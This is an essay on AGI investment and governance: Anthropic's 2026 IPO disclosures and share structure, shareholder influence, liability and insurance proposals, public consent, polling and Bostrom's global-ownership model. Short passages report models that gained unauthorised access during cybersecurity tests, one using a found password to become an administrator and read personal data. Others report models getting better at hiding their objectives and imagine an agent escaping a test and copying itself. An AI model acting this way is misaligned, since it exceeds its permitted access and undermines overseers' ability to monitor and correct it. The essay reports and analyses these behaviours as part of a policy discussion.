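For a donor who plans to fund safety research, one advantage of AI shares is that they are likely to be worth most when AI is advancing quickly, which may be when safety researchers most need money. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and $100 of AI shares would become $250 if progress is fast and $50 if it is slow. An ordinary fund would turn $100 into $150 either way, so the average return is the same. If a dollar of safety research does one unit of good when progress is slow and two when it is fast, donating the proceeds of the AI shares would do 275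 units of good on average, compared with 225 for the fund.

But the donor has to sell in time for researchers to use the money. Someone who waits for the highest price may still be holding the shares when the catastrophe happens. They would also lose money if governments imposed a pause, which could make them slow to support one even if they thought it necessary.

Sam Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic went wrong in another way, because none of the profit went to safety research. He said he meant to give away most of his fortune, and his foundation funded AI safety research. In 2022 his businesses put about $500 million into Anthropic. After his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers, and the bankruptcy estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

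Anthropic's founders have made a much larger promise. Each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each owns about 240 million shares, so at November's offering price of $83 a share, the pledges were together worth about $112 billion. The company also put about 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, into its Public Benefit Fund. As Lichtenberg describes it, the founders' pledge does not require them to spend the money on safety. Its value also depends on the success of a company whose work may be part of the danger.

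### What Anthropic told buyers

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The quoted sentence gives no probability, but Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

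The warning comes in the section on risk factors, which lists what could harm the company or its investors. Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Many of the risks are ordinary business problems, such as paying for computing power that customers turn out not to need.

Evidence suggests that Anthropic poorly understands the dangers of its own product. Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Nolan reports that some models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which Anthropic expects may make their alignment harder to measure. Anthropic described its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour as "incomplete".

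Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. That is reassuring about the models' motives but leaves doubt about the company's ability to contain them.

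These disclosures make it hard for professional investors to claim they didn't know about the risk. Anyone who read them needed a good reason to think the risk was worth taking.

### The sale

The warnings deterred few buyers. Anthropic had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 each, and by the Sunday before it set the price, investors had ordered nearly seven times the number on offer, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 for 980 million shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, before the banks took up their option to buy more shares.

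*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares were for small investors. That would have been about $16 billion of the original offering. Trading began the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offering price of $83, according to *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Euronews, 2026). Someone who had been allotted shares and was free to sell could have made a profit of about a third that morning without forming any view on how AGI might affect humanity.

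Even an investor who believed Amodei's estimate might have paid the full price. The shares would be worthless after human extinction, but so would cash, government bonds and a house. So an investor choosing among them cares mostly about what the shares will be worth if people survive. This would help explain the indifference analysts described before the sale, and it means a high share price is not evidence that AI is safe.

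According to Dina, Anthropic asked buyers in its prospectus to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms". The request would be more reasonable if buyers had more say in what the company does.

### What the shares control

The cover of Anthropic's filing calls its governance structure "novel". It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
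| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total, through a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
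| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters only | No |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic telling buyers that Class A shareholders would generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, more than the 1.1 billion sold in the offering, so they hold a large part of the remaining 49.9%. The technology companies that privately bought $26 billion of new shares got Class N, which normally carries no votes.

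Public shareholders would have more influence if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, and investors don't choose its trustees, who currently include the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

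Public benefit status doesn't give investors control either, because it leaves the directors to decide how to balance profit against other people's interests.

This protects Anthropic from shareholders who would replace its directors for being too cautious, but it also prevents shareholders who think the company is reckless from replacing them. Someone who buys Class A shares to steer Anthropic is relying on persuasion, which they could try just as well without owning any.

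### Letters and votes

Some investors tried persuasion before the sale. In mid-October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees public pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its plans until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) says the company contacted him that week. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution. On the day Anthropic priced its IPO, officials from five Democratic-led states were asking it to explain how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with selling shares, according to *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 东方财富网.

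Anthropic went ahead with the sale anyway. It had so many orders that it could have lost three-quarters of them and still sold every share, though perhaps at a lower price. The letters might have had more effect in a weaker market, or if the pension funds had agreed beforehand on specific conditions for buying.

Shareholders of other companies have put AI proposals to a vote. The trade union federation AFL-CIO made the proposals at Apple and Netflix:

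| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A similar report | About 43% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |

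All four failed, but these are high figures for proposals that management opposed, and directors may change course to avoid losing next time. None of the proposals was about losing control of AI. Their sponsors asked for information, which cautious fund managers can support more easily than a limit on what the company may build.

Shareholders have more influence when their votes are proportional to their ownership. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded large shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. At Anthropic, the founders could block such a campaign even if every other shareholder supported it. If 43% of Class A votes favoured a proposal and the founders cast their Class F votes against it, the proposal would get about 21% of all votes.

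### What the law asks

US law places almost no duties on an ordinary person who buys shares. The buyer doesn't have to find out what the company might do to other people. Most duties fall on the seller, which must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would think important. If a prospectus is seriously misleading, people who bought the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that ran the sale.

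Regulators check whether a company has disclosed enough, not whether it should get the money. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities". A company could in principle accurately disclose a substantial chance of human extinction and still sell its shares lawfully.

These rules protect people who buy shares, not bystanders. Anthropic had to describe harms the public might suffer because those harms could cost shareholders money through lawsuits, new regulations or lost customers. Chakravorti wants a separate account of what the public stands to lose. He also points out that Anthropic listed its candour as a risk, because its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A warning can help the company defend itself against a shareholder who claims to have been misled, but the same warning can help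 an injured bystander prove that the company knew of the danger.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public interest. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People affected by the company's conduct can't bring such a case unless they also own enough shares.

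A worried investor with a few million dollars could therefore buy the right to sue Anthropic's directors. Winning would be difficult, because directors meet the requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it, and many sensible people approve of building AGI. The investor would have a better chance against directors who released a model without reading its safety test results than against directors who read them and accepted the risk.

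Professional investors have stricter duties, but they owe them mainly to their clients. A pension fund manager can't usually turn down a good investment just to satisfy their own conscience. But they can consider whether a company is putting the rest of the fund's investments at risk.

### Losses that fall on other people

Limited liability means that shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, even if the company owes more than it can pay. This lets ordinary people invest without risking their homes. It can also make a gamble attractive to shareholders even when the gamble is bad for everyone else.

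Take a company worth $100 billion that could release a new model early. There is a 90% chance that it gains $20 billion, and a 10% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage to other people. If a court makes the company pay, the victims get its $100 billion and bear the remaining $900 billion themselves. The average results are:

- Shareholders: (0.9 × $20 billion) − (0.1 × $100 billion) = a gain of $8 billion
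- The public: 0.1 × $900 billion = a loss of $90 billion
- Everyone together: a loss of $82 billion

The shareholders should favour the release if they care only about the value of their shares. Without the cap, they would bear the whole $82 billion loss and reject the release. The threat of losing everything would outweigh the expected gain only if the company were worth at least $180 billion.

Anthropic is worth far more than that. At $83 a share, its value was about $1.49 trillion, so its shareholders have a great deal to lose from an accident and a reason to prevent one. But much of that value rests on hopes of future profits, and it would vanish along with the company's reputation. The victims could collect only from what was left, such as cash and any computing equipment the company owned.

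Investors who own a little of everything have another reason for caution. For example, a pension fund might have 1% of its money in an AI company and the rest spread across the economy. A rushed release might have a 95% chance of doubling the value of the AI shares, and a 5% chance of wiping them out and cutting the value of everything else by 30%. With those odds, the fund would lose about 0.6% of its value on average, while a founder with a whole fortune in the company would gain 90%.

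A diversified fund can have a purely financial reason to restrain a company whose founders want to speed it up. The pension funds that wrote to Anthropic were in this position. If the founders controlled the company through ordinary shares, they would have to listen if enough funds agreed, but with Class F they don't have to.

One remedy would be to remove the cap. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay for a company's injuries to others in proportion to their holdings. In the first example, someone with $10,000 of shares would lose the $10,000 and owe another $90,000. Few savers would accept that, and the shares might end up with people who had nothing else for a court to take. The rule would also be harsh on Class A shareholders, who would owe money for decisions they had no power to prevent.

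### Paying before the catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil instead proposes holding developers strictly liable for harms that arise from AI's distinctive dangers. They would have to pay even if they had been careful, as companies that blast with explosives often must. At present, an injured person usually has to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody knows how much care is enough.

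No court could collect damages after an extinction, so Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would be for the larger risk the developer had taken. The court would not need to find malice or recklessness, which courts usually require for punitive damages.

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the expected cost of the extinction risk is $80 million. The developer would face punitive damages only if the smaller accident happened, so to make it bear the full cost, the court would have to charge 100 times that amount, or $8 billion, which a large developer could pay.

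But if the chance of extinction were one in a million, the damages would have to be $8 trillion, which no company could pay. Limited liability would again protect shareholders from most of the cost. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual injury. The award would be 8 times the compensation at the lower risk and 8,000 times at the higher one.

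Courts would also need a way to choose between those probabilities, and experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of a thousand. Judges could still punish obvious near misses more heavily than they do now. An AI agent that broke out of a test and copied itself might do only a few thousand dollars' worth of damage, and an ordinary award for that amount would give its developer very little reason to be more careful.

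Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that they pay for some of the risk before anyone is hurt. In the earlier example, fully insuring against a 10% chance of $1 trillion in damage would cost at least $100 billion, so the company would not release a model that could earn it only $20 billion. If it first cut the chance of an accident to 1%, insurance would cost about $10 billion and the release could still be profitable. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the company's safety work, and could refuse to cover a model it didn't trust.

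Insurers may not be able to sell that much insurance. In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The United States has required nuclear power companies to carry insurance since 1957, but private cover and the industry's shared fund together provide only about $16 billion for an accident, and the law limits the companies' liability beyond that. A similar arrangement for AI would make developers pay for moderate accidents and leave the public to bear the cost of the worst ones.

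Insurers also have limited liability, and they would not have to pay claims after human extinction, so they would have no financial reason to charge for that risk. Compulsory insurance would reduce the risk only indirectly, where the precautions that prevent a billion-dollar accident also help prevent extinction. Better containment of AI agents probably helps prevent both, but a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice probably wouldn't make extinction less likely.

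Insurance would test what promoters tell investors. If promoters can show that a serious accident is very unlikely, insuring against one should be fairly cheap. Insurers charge more when they can't estimate a risk, so a developer that wanted a lower premium would have to pay for research into how dangerous its models are.

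## What say and what duties does the public have?

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill own no shares in an AI company and have no realistic way to sue one. After Anthropic's share sale, Direct Message News observed that investors can buy the upside but "nobody can buy out of the downside". But the public also helps to cause the danger and could help to limit it, because savers own parts of AI companies through their pensions and voters choose the governments that subsidise or restrain those companies.

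### Risking other people's lives

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 LessWrong post, compares building AGI to forced laser eye surgery. If a stranger drugged you in a dark alley and corrected your eyesight, you would have a serious complaint even if the operation went perfectly, because the stranger took away your choice. A company that builds AGI makes a much bigger choice for eight billion people, and would probably keep more of the gains than those people would. On this view, a good expected value can justify risking your own life, but not someone else's.

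The usual reply is that everyone imposes risks on others without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. The first commenter on the post said that the same argument would condemn industrialisation, and the post admits that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, since the pedestrians it endangers also take buses and receive deliveries. AGI doesn't meet it yet, because a few companies are imposing the risk and nobody has guaranteed everyone else a share of the gains.

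The size of the risk matters too. Britain's safety regulator normally limits the risk an industry may impose on a member of the public to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For workers, who know about the danger and are paid to face it, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade averages over 1% a year, more than 100 times the public limit.

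Other estimates are lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. The first estimate means an average risk of death of at least 1 in 37,000 a year, which could be within the limit, and the second means at least 1 in 7,000, which is over it. So the comparison with ordinary life works only if the lower estimates are right. British regulators expect a nuclear operator to show that its plant is safe enough, so the neighbours don't have to prove that it is unsafe.

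Delaying AGI also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, such as patients with fatal diseases who may have to wait longer for a cure. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, warns that an overcautious civilisation could block the technology it needed to survive some other threat. But a patient's willingness to take a risk, for example by joining a dangerous drug trial, doesn't justify imposing that risk on others.

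Still, the patient's case shows that unanimous consent can't be required, because a ban would also impose a risk on people who object to the ban. Young children and future generations can't consent at all. The best available substitute is a collective decision that people can accept as fair even when they lose, and for now only governments can make one.

### What people tell pollsters

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures tried to make public support a condition of building superintelligence. They called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October, and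 Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatures at more than 50,000.

Under the second condition, even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would stay banned if people didn't want it. That would address the complaint about the stranger in the alley. But the signatories didn't say how much support would be enough, or whose. The poll the institute released with the statement covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people.

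Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes that poll. Before asking how "superhuman AI" should be developed, the firm told respondents that such AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Two national polls in September 2026 covered the pace of AI more generally: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

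| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
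| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast; about a quarter at the right pace; 8% too slowly |

The split between the 30% and the 34% comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

Support for stopping depends heavily on the question asked. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Only 30% chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, although its condition was easier to meet, probably because Quinnipiac made people choose between stopping and slowing down, whereas the institute let them support several policies at once. Among people who knew least about AI, an immediate pause was the second most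 popular policy in the institute's poll, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development, so some may have agreed with whatever the pollsters suggested.

Campaigners have also overstated the results. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to include everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

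CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. People may be more willing to rule out superintelligence than to stop AI in general. In October 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found milder, mixed views when it surveyed 2,519 adults about the risks and benefits of AI as a whole in October 2025, days after the institute's poll.

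The polls are good evidence that most Americans want AI developers to be slower and more careful, but weaker evidence that most want them to stop. They give almost no support to a promoter who says the public wants AGI sooner. But people do want the benefits AGI might bring. In the institute's poll, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts.

### Owning AGI without deciding to

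Many of the people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast own shares in the companies building it, through index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to their market value. Its manager doesn't consider whether a company is dangerous. If Anthropic joins the list, the fund buys its shares, and everyone whose pension is in the fund becomes a part-owner. Many savers didn't choose the fund, because their employer enrolled them. Savers in these funds probably already own some of Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Google's parent company.

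These stakes are usually small. Suppose the US stock market is worth $70 trillion and someone has $50,000 in a fund that tracks all of it. Index funds generally weight each company by the value of the shares that the public can trade. If Anthropic's were only the $93.5 billion of shares in its offering, the saver would own about $67 worth. None of that money would go directly to Anthropic, whereas a $20-a-month subscription gives an AI company $240 a year, some of which it can spend on research. A worried saver who pays for a chatbot should probably reconsider the subscription before changing their pension.

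In practice, fund managers cast the votes attached to these shares. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares this to a representative democracy, in which many people delegate decisions to a few. Unlike voters, savers can't vote a fund manager out, but they can move their money, and some managers now let them choose a voting policy. Owning shares through a fund is not consent to what the company does, and it creates at most a small duty to use whatever choice the fund offers.

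### Selling AGI to the world

Bostrom wants to make wide ownership a deliberate policy. In his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and people anywhere can buy their shares. Sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Charities could hold shares on behalf of people too poor to buy them.

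As an illustration, he suggests three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, all earning profits. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and the company could give the 1,000-vote shares to its founders and other key parties.

The government of the company's home country could still ban unsafe products, stop work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, and require checks against spying. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. To make these promises more credible, the company could put data centres in several countries or give foreign governments a way to switch them off. For example, nine countries might each hold a key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending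 approval. It would then take six countries to shut the data centres down.

Bostrom mainly wants to prevent a government from seizing AGI and a rival from doing something desperate to avoid losing the race. If Chinese officials and investors owned part of an American AGI company, they would have less to lose if it finished first. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make China give up its own projects now, but shared ownership might make them less urgent.

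He also argues that his model is fairer than a nationalised American project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for share ownership today, which is only slightly more equal. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares, while a person with no savings has no votes and faces the same catastrophe. Taxes could spread the profits more evenly, but they would not spread control over the companies.

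*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects other objections. China limits foreign investment, and investors may not trust even the United States to keep its promises. The model also does little by itself about misuse or loss of control, and it doesn't prepare for a pause. Bostrom replies that governments could add measures against misuse and loss of control, but accepts that people who want a pause need a different proposal.

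Wei Dai, who turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic's first round, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. According to Algon, Bostrom answered that it might be bad to punish people financially for responding to incentives society had allowed, and that moral blame is a better tool. He would accept higher taxes, as long as they didn't approach 100%. This is a reasonable defence of people who have already invested, but it is less convincing for future investors, who would learn that governments meant to protect the fortune of whoever got ahead. Governments could reduce that incentive by announcing the higher taxes before people invested.

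The plan's central mechanism could also work against safety. Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure, but they might also oppose a safety rule that cut the share price. A government would still have the legal power to halt development, but millions of its voters would lose money if it did. Wide ownership is more likely to help if AI shares are a small part of each person's wealth, because people would then have more to lose from an accident than from a delay.

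The model could also make the race respectable. In a preamble to his paper, Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" and writes that he doesn't have a very high level of conviction in it. If the model included several companies, it would officially approve roughly the competition that exists now, which could attract more money. If it included only one, that company could slow down without losing to a rival, but only if governments suppressed its competitors. Countries could avoid funding the race directly by buying only existing shares.

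### A risk statement for people who don't invest

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants people outside Anthropic to get information rather than shares. He points out that the modern prospectus developed after the railway manias to tell investors what they might lose. He proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement" about how its products could harm everyone else.

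Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records how severe each risk is, whom it harmed and whether a remedy is ready. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The statement he proposes would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have enough time and authority to overrule it.

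Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but it doesn't require the corporation to make the report public. Publishing it would be an easy improvement. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

A register of past harms is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because extinction could not appear in it until it was too late to act. To cover catastrophe, the Public Risk Statement would need the results of dangerous-capability tests, the company's own range of risk estimates and the findings that would make the company stop. Reading the statement would still not amount to consent, because a member of the public alarmed by it could only ask a regulator, a court or a politician to act, whereas an investor who dislikes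 a prospectus can refuse to buy the shares.

### Governments that promote and restrain

Many of those politicians are promoting AI themselves. In January 2025 President Trump hosted OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House when they announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. The money was to come from private investors, but Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. OpenAI mentioned AGI by name in its announcement, so this was plainly AGI promotion.

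*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposed more than 90 federal measures, including faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. It directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. Its stated aim was scientific discovery, not AGI, but AI that can automate research is a large part of what AGI companies want to build.

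The European Union both promotes investment in AI and regulates it. In February 2025 it launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In the United States, California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Three months later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

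A government that wants its country to lead in AI is badly placed to judge whether developers are being careful. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics had complained for years that it put promotion first. Governments could separate the two jobs for AI by giving a safety regulator its own budget and the power to delay projects that other officials support.

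Americans had a chance to influence AI policy in the midterm elections of November 2026. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported before the vote that Trump opposed slowing AI because he feared China would gain an advantage, and that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026) reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress.

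Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI probably didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did badly and those favouring safety did well. Transformer's publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, so it has some reason to welcome that result. Strong AI laws have become more likely, but they would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

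Elections can give a government the authority to restrain AI companies, but a government can learn little from them about how much danger people would accept. In the election, a voter who wanted slower AI but cared more about taxes or abortion might have chosen a candidate who opposed slowing it down. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who did trust one were almost evenly divided.

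### What citizens can fairly be asked to do

The four grounds for giving one person a heavier duty than another are contribution, knowledge, power and benefit, and an ordinary citizen ranks low on all of them. *Priority AI risks*, a summary of the MIT expert study, reports the experts' concern that the people at greatest risk are not those with the most power or obligation to reduce that risk. It would be unfair to also require the people in danger to become experts.

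Citizens may not need to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction to have a say. Mandel notes that 912 college graduates in a survey estimated the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2%, compared with a median of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. He thinks it's unclear why experts and the public agree, and both groups may have been reading the same news. But if experts can't agree on the probability, a company can't fairly dismiss citizens for not knowing it.

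Citizens are also entitled to decide questions that expertise can't settle, such as how much danger a cure for cancer is worth and who should have to prove that a system is safe. Ireland prepared for a hard decision of this kind by convening an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. Two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly could consider whether to permit superintelligence, though its members would depend on companies for much of the evidence, and new models might outdate that evidence within months.

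Companies that want public support owe the public honest information. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites a United Nations advisory body's warning that there is so much information about AI that people struggle to separate hype from reality. A promoter who adds to this confusion can't justify excluding people from decisions about AGI on the grounds that they don't understand it.

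In return, it is fair to ask citizens to face the downsides of what they want. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but that answer is easy to give when nobody mentions a specific downside. Pollsters could ask whether people would still want a slowdown if it delayed a treatment their family needed by two years, or if China refused to slow down.
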